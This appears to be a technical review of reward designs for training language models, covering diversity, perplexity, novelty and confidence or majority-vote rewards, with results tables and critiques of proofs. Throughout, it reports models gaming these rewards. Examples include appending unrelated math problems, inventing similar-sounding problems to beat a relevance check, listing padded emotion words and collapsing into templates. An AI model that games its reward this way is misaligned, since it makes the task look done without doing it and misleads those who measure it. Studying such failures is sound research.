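Rewarding pairwise distance led to two dominant cities, as expected from the argument about clusters. Rewarding the determinant produced 11 cities, but in unequal numbers. The perplexity of that distribution is about 4.6, so the recommendations are as varied as an even choice among four or five cities. The perplexity is 3.0 for pairwise distance and 1.1 for quality alone.

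The two dominant cities, New Orleans and Asheville, are both in the southern United States, which is a little odd. The embeddings cover the reasons as well as the city names, so the distance between the two clusters may come mostly from the reasons. A count of cities doesn't show whether the reasons also became more varied.

### What diversity costs in quality

Chen and colleagues also tested DQO on summaries, short stories, general instructions and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A separate reward model, a network trained to score responses, supplied the quality score during training, even for mathematics. The results below show reward model scores for the general instructions (a dataset called Dolly) and the percentage of problems solved for GSM8K. The entropy bonus is an earlier method that rewards a model for spreading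 its probabilities more evenly.

| Task and training | Distinct-4 | 1 − self-BLEU | Score, one response | Score, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, quality only | 0.64 | 0.41 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Instructions, entropy bonus | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Instructions, DQO | 0.69 | 0.46 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K, quality only | 0.32 | 0.09 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, entropy bonus | 0.38 | 0.12 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
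| GSM8K, DQO | 0.42 | 0.14 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

DQO made responses more diverse on both tasks with little or no loss of quality. The entropy bonus did slightly better on mathematics but much worse on instructions. A diversity score can mean little by itself. On GSM8K, a method that rewards unlikely answers reached a distinct-4 of 0.86, more than twice DQO's, while its best-of-ten score fell to 80.4.

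Raising the weight α shows the trade-off within DQO on the instruction task:

| Weight α | Distinct-4 | Score, one response | Score, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| 2.0 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |

Chen and colleagues describe the improvements in quality and diversity as robust across a wide range of weights. But at weights of 1.5 and above, a single response scores worse than it would without the diversity reward, and only a user who samples several responses and keeps the best still benefits. Increasing the group size from two to eight at α = 1 raised distinct-4 from 0.62 to 0.79, while the score for a single response stayed between 5.64 and 5.92. These scores are also inconsistent between the paper's tables. A later comparison gives 6.56 instead of 5.92 for what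 appears to be the same setting, a difference larger than DQO's gain over the baseline.

Although the identity matrix serves as a numerical fix, reducing its weight has much the same effect as a large increase in the weight of diversity. When Chen and colleagues cut the matrix's weight to a tenth with α = 1, distinct-4 on the instruction task rose to 0.96 and the score for one response fell to 3.44. In the four-answer example above, the same cut widens the gap between the two pairs and the moderately different answers from 0.36 to 2.70.

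Human judgements are a useful check because a model can improve its distinct-n or self-BLEU score by changing its wording alone. Participants compared groups of four responses to each of 18 prompts. On average, they judged DQO's responses more diverse for 17 prompts and equally diverse for the other. They judged only diversity, so this doesn't show that they would have found the extra variety useful.

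### Correct answers with irrelevant endings

Chen and colleagues used a reward model for mathematics because a simpler reward had failed. They had first combined the diversity bonus with a reward for a correct final answer on GSM8K. The model learned to solve the problem, which earned the correctness reward, and then add unrelated text, which made its responses more diverse.

In one example, the model correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then starts on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The answer check ignores this addition, but the embedding covers the whole response. The model can therefore add a different irrelevant ending each time, much as an agent with a remote control can choose when to produce a new picture on the noisy TV.

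GRPO may strengthen the incentive. A model that solves 77% of problems on average will get all four answers in a group right at least 35% of the time. The correctness rewards are then equal, so if the diversity bonus is added before normalisation, it alone determines which of the four answers become more probable. A KL penalty would probably not help much, because a second mathematics problem is fairly natural text for a model trained on mathematics.

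The researchers then multiplied the diversity bonus by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would reduce the bonus. The model got around this too. It correctly worked out that a man called Bobby spends five hours on lunches and breaks, then invented and answered a new problem about walking Bobby's dog. The new problem is irrelevant to the question, but it shares a name and a style with the prompt, which keeps the similarity high.

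Replacing the answer check with a reward model that reads the whole response stopped the padding. The paper gives examples of padding but does not report how often it occurred. The drawback is that a learned estimate of quality replaces a reliable test of correctness. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since researchers commonly train reasoning models on final answers alone. Measuring diversity only up to the final answer would remove the reward for padding after it, but the model could then put the irrelevant text before the answer.

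### Padding with emotion words

Extrinsic rewards can also encourage padding. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to list the emotions of people in videos. The reward is extrinsic because it compares the model's words with labels written by people. The metric treats synonyms as the same emotion, so adding them doesn't lower the score, and each extra word is another chance to match a label. The model learned to give long lists of emotions.

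Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by one of three penalties whenever the model lists more words (m) than there are labels (n). The third column gives the multiplier for six words and three labels:

| Penalty | Formula | Multiplier, six words for three labels | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| Logarithmic | log n / log m | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| Proportional | n / m | 0.50 | 67.79 |
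| Strict | 1 / (m − n + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though the strict one also made the reward deteriorate during training. The model without a penalty has the best test score because the test uses the same metric as the reward, so anyone who checked only the scores would have taken the padding for a small improvement. The logarithmic penalty, which is meant to be the mildest, gives no reward to any list with more than one label when the video has only one, because log n is then zero.

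### A bonus for improbable answers

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a model for answers that are improbable under its own policy, rather than comparing texts with each other. A later section discusses the objection that such signals are not curiosity. The researchers first tried a more conventional approach, grouping answers by their embeddings and giving a bonus of 1/√N for the Nth answer in a group. Most reasoning texts landed in the same group or neighbouring ones, so the counts couldn't distinguish one line of reasoning from another. If DQO's embeddings have the same weakness, this may help explain the padding, because changing the subject would move an embedding further than solving the problem in a new way.

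The bonus that Dai and colleagues settled on is the average surprise per token,

B = −(1/T) · Σ ln π(token | question and text so far)

where T is the number of tokens and π is the current policy. This is the natural logarithm of the answer's perplexity. It has the advantage of needing no other network, since the training algorithm already computes the probabilities.

Since expected surprise equals entropy, the bonus on average rewards a model for being random, and by itself it would be highest for a model that chose every token with equal probability. Dai and colleagues stress that an ordinary entropy bonus is the same whichever token the model chooses, while theirs is smaller for an answer that the model wrote confidently. The model therefore gets less reward for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one, and more for an unusual correct answer than for a familiar one.

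To keep the model from writing improbable nonsense, they cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, α·B)

The settings are κ = 3 and α = 1, and ω is a weight that falls during training. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the total at full weight lies between 1 and 1.33 for correct answers and between −1 and −0.67 for wrong ones. An answer reaches the cap when its perplexity is about 1.4, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.72. Making the text less probable than that earns nothing more. The cap therefore removes any reason to write gibberish, provided the model can reach it with ordinary text.

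### Gains and decay schedules

Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems using GRPO, with and without the bonus. The bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which the paper rounds to about 3, on both the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult competition for American school students. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than one additional problem per attempt at the full set. The share of 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%.

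These gains depended on removing the bonus during training:

| Schedule for the weight ω | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decline | 48.7% |
| Cosine-shaped decline | 49.7% |
| High at first, then an abrupt drop | 50.6% |

When the perplexity bonus had a constant weight, the model's entropy kept fluctuating and the policy didn't settle. A bonus for visiting new rooms declines by itself as the agent runs out of them. The perplexity bonus also falls for any answer that training makes more probable, but a language model can always write some other improbable answer, so the designer has to turn the bonus off. The reported gain of 2.4 points is for the schedule that did best of the four on the same benchmarks, so it may be somewhat too optimistic.

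Early in ordinary GRPO training, correct answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones. This difference gradually vanished, and the model became as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. With the bonus, the difference persisted. Rewards for low perplexity or entropy, the subject of the next section, push the model in the opposite direction from the bonus.

Dai and colleagues tested another bonus in which several networks estimate how likely a partial answer is to succeed, and the model earns more where the estimates disagree, much as with forward models in a maze. With 16 estimators, average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for PPO, a training method that already learns such estimates. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the disagreement is proportional to a count-based bonus. But the constant of proportionality is zero when every estimator trains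 on all the data, and in the experiments that worked about as well as training each on half, so the proof doesn't fully explain why the method helps.

### Capping the reward or the advantage

Dai and colleagues argue that their cap preserves the penalty for wrong answers because the bonus can't turn a negative reward positive. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong. Without the bonus, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the group. With bonuses of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.33, their rewards are −0.90, −0.85, −0.80 and −0.67, and their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, +0.1 and +1.6. Training makes the most improbable wrong answer more likely, and gives it a larger advantage than a correct answer gets in a group with two right and two wrong.

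This may be acceptable as exploration, since the familiar answers were wrong too. But the cap protects the task reward less than its formula suggests. On problems that the model always gets wrong, training reinforces answers based on the bonus alone.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies its cap after GRPO has computed the advantages. The bonus can raise a positive advantage by at most half and shrink a negative one by at most half, so an advantage of −1 can rise only to −0.5. When all the answers earn the same task reward, their advantages are zero and the cap allows no bonus. Novelty alone therefore can't make a wrong answer more probable. But the bonus also has no effect on problems the model never solves, where exploration might help most.

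### Filtering out cheap novelty

*Count Counts* measures novelty by estimating how many times the model has produced a state, here the text up to a given token. Each time the state occurs, the algorithm flips 20 coins and records each as +1 or −1, and a second network learns to predict these values from the state. The values are drawn afresh at every visit, as in the method of Fang and colleagues, so the best prediction for each coin is the average of its values so far. After n visits, the average square of the 20 predictions should be about 1/n, so its inverse estimates the count.

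The network gave high novelty scores to unusual steps in a solution, but also to specialised mathematical terms and to Python code, which was useless because the model could not run it. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter the bonus. They keep only the 30% of tokens with the highest novelty in each answer, and of these only the ones in continuous runs, because an isolated rare word is weak evidence about the reasoning. They then discard code, meaningless repetition and rare characters whose only effect is to raise the bonus.

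They tested the filters by removing them, with these average results on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| Bonus with all filters | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| Without the filters for high novelty and continuous runs | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| Without the filter for code, repetition and rare characters | 38.9% | 63.8% |

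Without the last filter, the novelty reward did worse than no novelty reward. That experiment kept the cap, so limiting the size of the bonus wasn't enough when the bonus went to the wrong text. With the filter, the method also raised the accuracy of a model that writes database queries from 74.7% to 78.0% on an unfamiliar test set.

The filter depends on the designer's knowledge of the task. Code is irrelevant in these mathematics problems but is the answer in a database task, and Zhang and colleagues say that users may need to configure this step for each task. The filter can also miss tricks that no one has seen yet. Chen and colleagues' model, for example, padded its answers with ordinary mathematics problems, which contain no code, odd characters or obvious repetition.

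Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of these training methods, argue that every additional reward term gives the policy something new to exploit. They consider it an open question whether curiosity-driven rewards can guide open-ended writing without reward hacking. The caps described above are of limited help for such writing, because they set the size of the bonus by a task reward, and a poem has no correct answer on which to base one. A designer could use a reward model's score instead, but the model being trained could then exploit errors in that score as well as in the measure of novelty.

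## Confidence and agreement rewards, and why they reinforce what a model already favours

In *CDE*, Dai and colleagues gave a model a bonus for improbable answers. Other researchers do the opposite and reward a model for being confident in its text or for giving the same answer repeatedly. This is the language-model version of rewarding an agent for low surprise. These rewards need no answer key, so a developer can use them on any question the model can attempt. They rest on the assumption that confident or repeated answers are more often right.

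### Why repeated and confident answers tend to be right

Even if a model solves a problem correctly only 30% of the time, a vote among many attempts can still find the right answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is because correct attempts all agree, while mistakes tend to scatter. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets only 7% of the votes. According to *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), even a correct answer that appears 20% of the time can win if all the wrong answers differ. On the GSM8K school maths problems, voting among 40 attempts raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

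The argument fails when mistakes cluster, for example because a question is easy to misread in a particular way. Accuracy rises with the number of attempts only where the right answer is the model's most probable one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also states that it always rises. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The sample may be unrepresentative, which becomes exponentially less likely with more attempts. Or the model's most probable answer may be wrong, and then more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the paper's bound implies that the vote is wrong at least 86% of the time with 101 attempts and at least 99.9% of the time with 401.

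The evidence for confidence is weaker. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer each of a set of competition problems 64 times. Correct answers had higher self-certainty on average. But on mathematics problems, picking the most confident answer was less accurate than a majority vote, and they warn that a few answers with spuriously high confidence can distort the choice. Confidence may also become less trustworthy as a solution gets longer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the calibration error of token probabilities, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth.

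### The formulas

In the table, T is the number of tokens in a text y, π_t is the model's distribution for token t given everything before it, H is entropy, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ π_t) |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) · Σ H(π_t) |
| Sequence probability | π₁(y₁) · π₂(y₂) · … · π_T(y_T) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) · Σ ln π_t(y_t) |
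| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among N rollouts, otherwise 0 |

The average log-probability, which some papers loosely call trajectory-level entropy, is the *CDE* bonus with its sign reversed. "Majority" is also a loose term, because the most common answer can win with far fewer than half the votes.

Self-certainty and entropy look like two versions of the same measure, but they can disagree. For a vocabulary of V tokens, self-certainty at one position is

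KL(U ‖ π_t) = −(1/V) · Σ log₂ [V · π_t(j)]

where the sum covers every token j, and each counts equally however improbable it is. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens. In one case, the model gives a single token a probability of 0.99, and in another it gives two tokens 0.495 each. All the remaining tokens have a probability of one in a million. The entropy is about 0.2 bits in the first case and 1.2 bits in the second, since the model is torn between two options. Self-certainty is 6.64 bits in both cases. It mainly measures how firmly the model has ruled out the rest of the vocabulary, and it has no upper limit, because an improbable token can always become more improbable.

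### What each formula favours besides correctness

Sequence probability favours short texts, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 0.35. A hundred-token text needs about 0.99 per token to match that, so a careful derivation can score lower than a short, hasty guess.

Dividing by length removes this bias. *No Free Lunch* (2025) averages the log-probability over tokens, whereas an earlier method summed it. But averaging rewards padding with predictable text. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit, and the model then repeats its last sentence for another 150 tokens with an entropy of 0.02 bits each. The entropy reward improves from −1 to about −0.27, although the solution is no better. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports both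 the shortening and the repetition in training.

Any reward for predictable text also favours templates. For example, the word after "let us solve this step by" is easy to predict, whatever the problem is. Self-certainty should share this weakness, although Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, chose it partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long texts than entropy or perplexity. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, perplexity, which is calculated from average log-probability, also disproportionately favoured responses that contained no answer.

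The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, not on style, length or reasoning. A lucky guess therefore receives as much reward as a proof, and a model that answered "1" to every question would receive the full reward every time.

### How one round of training changes the odds

He and colleagues start from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Here β is the weight of the penalty (λ in the first section), and logarithms are natural:

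maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for texts that reach the most common answer and 0 for all others. The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of every text in the first group by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales. If the majority answer has a total probability p, its new odds are

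p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

He and colleagues then make the new policy the reference for the next round. If the same answer keeps winning, k fully optimised rounds multiply its odds by e^(k/β).

Suppose β is 1 and the model's most common answer to a question is wrong. It gives this answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various others 25% of the time. The odds of the wrong answer start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and each round multiplies them by about 2.72:

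| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The calculation does not depend on the leading answer being wrong. If the 40% answer were correct, the model's accuracy on this question would rise from 40% to 93%, and the training reward would rise in the same way.

The compounding depends on resetting the reference after each round. With the original model as a fixed reference, the wrong answer would rise to 64% and stay there. In practice, a fixed reference may provide little restraint, because developers choose small KL penalties. Zhao et al. used a fixed initial model with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.005. For a majority-vote reward, the formula would then multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. This is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards,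 but the limit would be far above 64%. He et al. used no KL penalty in their default runs.

### What the convergence theorem proves

Real training takes only a small step toward each round's optimum, then draws new rollouts and votes again. He and colleagues state a theorem for this case, which assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that each update increases its probability, a condition they call effective learning. They conclude that this probability converges to 1, and that the probability of other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round.

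The second assumption is too weak for that conclusion. A probability could go from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, rising every time but never passing 0.5.

The proof in Appendix A.2 uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η_min of the distance between the current probability and the best one for that round. This is sufficient because the best probability is higher than the current one unless the current one is already 0 or 1, so the probability can't settle below 1.

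One inequality in the proof points the wrong way. It gives a bound on how slowly the error can shrink, but the true rate is slower than this bound when the majority answer is still far from certain. The repair is simple. If p₀ is the starting probability of the majority answer and a = e^(1/β), the error shrinks in every round by at least the factor

1 − η_min · (a − 1)·p₀ / (1 + (a − 1)·p₀)

which is below 1. The convergence is therefore still geometric, but the advertised rate of e^(−1/β) applies only to full steps, and only once the answer is nearly certain. If each update covered a tenth of the distance in the example, the wrong answer would need about 38 rounds to reach 93%, instead of three.

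The theorem also describes the final policy, in which different texts that reach the majority answer should keep their original proportions. The model would then become certain of the answer but not of the wording. Full steps preserve these proportions, but for partial steps the proof tracks only the answer's total probability, so a real update could also favour some of these texts over others.

The proof is therefore conditional. If one answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes enough progress, its probability goes to 1. Whether a neural network meets these conditions has to be tested. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The most common answer to each problem started at between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, reached between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50, and never lost the lead. This is good evidence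 for the mechanism, but four problems are too few to establish how often it operates, and the paper's default is 8 rollouts.

### When the vote is close

With only eight rollouts, the assumption of a stable majority is doubtful for the 40–35 example. In a single vote, the right answer beats the leading wrong one about 36% of the time and ties with it about 16% of the time. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed to identify the most probable answer grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is its lead. For a lead of 5 percentage points, 1/Δ² is 400, and even with 400 rollouts the right answer would come out ahead about one time in eight.

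An answer that starts behind can overtake the leader early and go on to win, because each vote changes the odds for the next. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a race between answers. In one of its simulations, with ten options and two close leaders, the answer that started second won 30% of the runs. Such reversals are more likely when the initial gap is small relative to the noise in the votes, and larger learning steps increase the effect of that noise.

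They also find that, in a neural network, the answer that starts out most probable can be at a disadvantage even without noise. Answers share parameters, so an update that makes a third answer less probable can lower the probability of one leading answer more than the other. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. In the question sets that they continued training on, none of the 1,792 answers that reached a probability of 95% later lost its lead. One answer does tend to take over, as the theorem predicts, but when the leading answers start out close in probability, it may not be the one that was ahead.

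### Extending the argument to other confidence rewards

For the total log-probability of a text, the same formula for the best policy gives a neat result. Setting r(y) = ln π(y) and using the current policy as the reference gives

π*(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. Three texts with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% move to 46%, 36% and 18% after one round, and to 73%, 25% and 2% after three. The most likely text gains more slowly than under majority voting, which rewards only the winning answer, because its reward here is only slightly higher than the runner-up's.

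He et al. put most of these rewards into one framework. Each reward compares the model's distribution with an anchor and pushes the model either away from it, as with the uniform distribution, or towards it, as with the token the model wrote. For the rewards that pull towards a sharp anchor, they offer what they call a proof sketch. If a more probable text always earns a higher reward, training widens its lead in probability, which keeps its reward higher.

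This condition holds for sequence probability but can fail when the reward is averaged over tokens. A text of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.35, while a text of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.98, has a total probability of 0.13. The longer text is less probable but has a higher average log-probability, so an averaged reward would reinforce it, which is consistent with the tendency towards padding. Token-level entropy doesn't satisfy the condition in general either, because an improbable word can open a passage in which every later word is predictable.

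The sketch leaves out self-certainty. He et al. note that a probable text and a very improbable one can both have high self-certainty, so the argument that leads keep growing doesn't apply. They still expect this reward to make the model more deterministic, because it penalises spread-out distributions, and their experiments support this. But the theorem covers only majority voting, and the paper's broader claim that all intrinsic methods converge towards sharpening is based on the sketch and on observation.

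### Questions that share a network

All these calculations treat one question in isolation, but a model trains on many at once. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that with batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own contribution to the update. The rest came from the other questions.

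Rewarding a wrong majority answer may do little harm to the model's performance on that question. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the batch's combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The updates from wrong answers to different questions point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while those from correct answers partly align.

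Errors of the same kind on every question don't cancel. The researchers compared the expected update from various rewards with the update from an answer key, using the same responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A value of 1 means the same direction, and sampling error can take an estimate slightly above it:

| Reward | Agreement with the answer key |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| Answer key with about 20% of rewards flipped at random | 1.01 |
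| Answer key with about 20% flipped by a rule based on length | 0.29 |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 |
| Self-certainty, corrected for length | 0.97 |
| Length of the response | −0.42 |

This makes the side effects of the formulas more important than their average accuracy. A preference for short, repetitive or templated text applies to every question, so it accumulates across a batch, while wrong majority answers mostly don't accumulate unless many questions trigger the same misconception. Agreement on a single update also doesn't guarantee the same result after many updates. Over nine steps, the errors from majority voting built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and the model trained with the answer key ended ahead.

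### When sharpening helps

If the right answer is a model's most common one but appears only 40% of the time, a user who asks once gets a wrong answer more often than not. A user who asks a hundred times and takes the most common answer will usually get the right one. Sharpening trains the model to give that answer on the first attempt. This makes the model reliable on questions it used to get right only some of the time, but it doesn't teach the model anything it couldn't already produce.

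Complete sharpening would make a model always give its most likely answer, so its accuracy on a single attempt would equal the share of questions on which that answer is right. Suppose a model averages 45% on 100 questions. If its most likely answer is right on 60 of them, sharpening raises its accuracy to 60%. If that answer is right on only 30, because on many of the others the model gives one particular wrong answer slightly more often than the right one, its accuracy falls to 30%.

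In theory, this limit holds for each question in isolation, but training can exceed it. In one experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, majority-vote training raised the majority vote's accuracy on 500 competition problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening alone can't do that, since it only increases the lead of answers that were already winning. Some right answers must have overtaken wrong ones, presumably because of what the model learned from other questions.

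When the leading answer is wrong, sharpening also makes the error harder to correct later. In the 40–35 example, 97% of groups of eight rollouts initially contain the right answer. After three rounds, only 28% do, so even after a switch to an answer key, most groups would have no correct answer to reinforce. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* (2026) is named after the period early in training when a minority of rollouts still give the right answer and the error can still be corrected.

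## What happens when models are trained on their own confidence

In theory, training a model on its own confidence first makes it more reliable, then leaves it certain of whichever answers it favoured at the start. In experiments, models improve quickly, but the later results are often worse than the theory predicts. Accuracy can fall below its starting point, and in several runs it fell to zero.

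### Results without an answer key

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. It is GRPO with self-certainty in place of the reward for a correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained it with the known answers and with majority-vote rewards. They then tested all the versions on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicting the output of programs (CRUXEval-O):

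| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Zhao and colleagues say that Intuitor matches training on known answers in mathematics, though it scored 2 to 3 points lower. It did much better on code, even though none of the training problems involved code. They attribute the code result to a reward that covers the whole text rather than just the final answer.

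The LiveCodeBench result depended on a KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.005. Without the penalty, the score was 8.1%, below that of the untrained model. The advantage also disappeared in larger models. Intuitor scored 19.0% with 7 billion parameters, compared with 20.0% for training on known answers, and 30.0% with 14 billion, compared with 29.6%. On CRUXEval-O, Intuitor kept an advantage of about 4 points at both of these sizes.

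Wilson and colleagues point out that gains in this field can also come from contamination, where a model has already seen the test problems. Zhao and colleagues also tried Intuitor on other model families, including OLMo-2, whose training data is public. OLMo-2's score on competition mathematics rose from 30.2% to 37.2% after training with self-certainty and to 37.4% after training with known answers, so contamination of the Qwen models is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

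### What the early gains consist of

Training with Intuitor raised the share of GSM8K problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved from 0.2% to 71.1%. The untrained model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and training mostly taught it to give usable answers, since a reward for confidence can't have taught it arithmetic. Something similar probably happened with Qwen3-14B, which scored 79.4% on competition problems before training but only 48.0% on much easier school problems. Intuitor raised its score on the school problems to 86.4%.

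*No Free Lunch* tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards on several base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps, mainly because the models got better at following instructions, while their reasoning improved only a little. Accuracy then fell, in some cases below its starting level. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders, became rarer during training. Models that already followed instructions gained little or got worse.

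Intuitor's gains came just as early. After ten steps, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on competition problems, ahead of the version trained on known answers at that point. Both scores are slightly higher than Intuitor's final scores in the table.

### Frozen and updating scorers

Self-certainty depends on which model computes it. In the results above, the scorer was the current policy, so it changed with every update. Zhao and colleagues also tried a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to answer the question and then append an already-solved problem. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Chen and colleagues saw the same padding with a reward for diversity, which is nearly the opposite of a reward for confidence. Training remained stable with the updating scorer, and Zhao and colleagues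 conclude that updating prevents this kind of reward hacking.

A frozen scorer has fixed weaknesses, which the policy can learn to exploit over the whole training run. But an updating scorer is the same network as the policy, so if padded answers get higher rewards, training also makes the scorer more confident in padded answers.

An appendix to the same paper describes this problem in the 7-billion-parameter model. Even before training, the model tended to answer the given question and then start on an unrelated one. With the original recipe, this got worse during training, even though the scorer kept updating. Zhao and colleagues stabilised the run with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 answers per question instead of 7.

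Longer runs are a harder test. The main results for Intuitor come from one pass through the 7,500 problems, or about 59 updates. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models with Intuitor for 200 to 340 steps and measured accuracy on GSM8K:

| Model | Peak | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.9% at step 40 | 0.0% at step 340 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.5% at step 40 | 0.0% at step 340 |
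| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% at step 20 | 0.0% at step 240 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 76.0% at step 40 | 61.5% at step 200 |

The scorer updated throughout all four runs. In the smallest model, responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100 and became templates whose answers the test could no longer parse. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is less damning because its run apparently used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Zhao and colleagues had already reported that the same model deteriorated at this rate but not at one-third of it. Still, the other models also declined, so updating the scorer at best removes one way of gaming the reward.

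Evidence also conflicts on whether self-certainty remains a good guide to correctness. Zhao and colleagues found that confidence separated right from wrong mathematics answers better in a model trained with Intuitor than in one trained on known answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that after 105 training steps, confidence had risen for both right and wrong programs, and the gap between them had narrowed. The two papers share two authors but differ in tasks, models and amount of training.

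### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset. At first the model did as well as one trained on the known answers, or slightly better. Then its accuracy on competition problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

To check whether poor settings caused the decline, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five intrinsic rewards. Some settings delayed it considerably, but nearly all the runs eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

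*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three competition tests. When the training problems came from DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at a level about 75% as good as the final result of training with known answers. Then the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped, and accuracy collapsed. On an easier set of problems, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes through the data.

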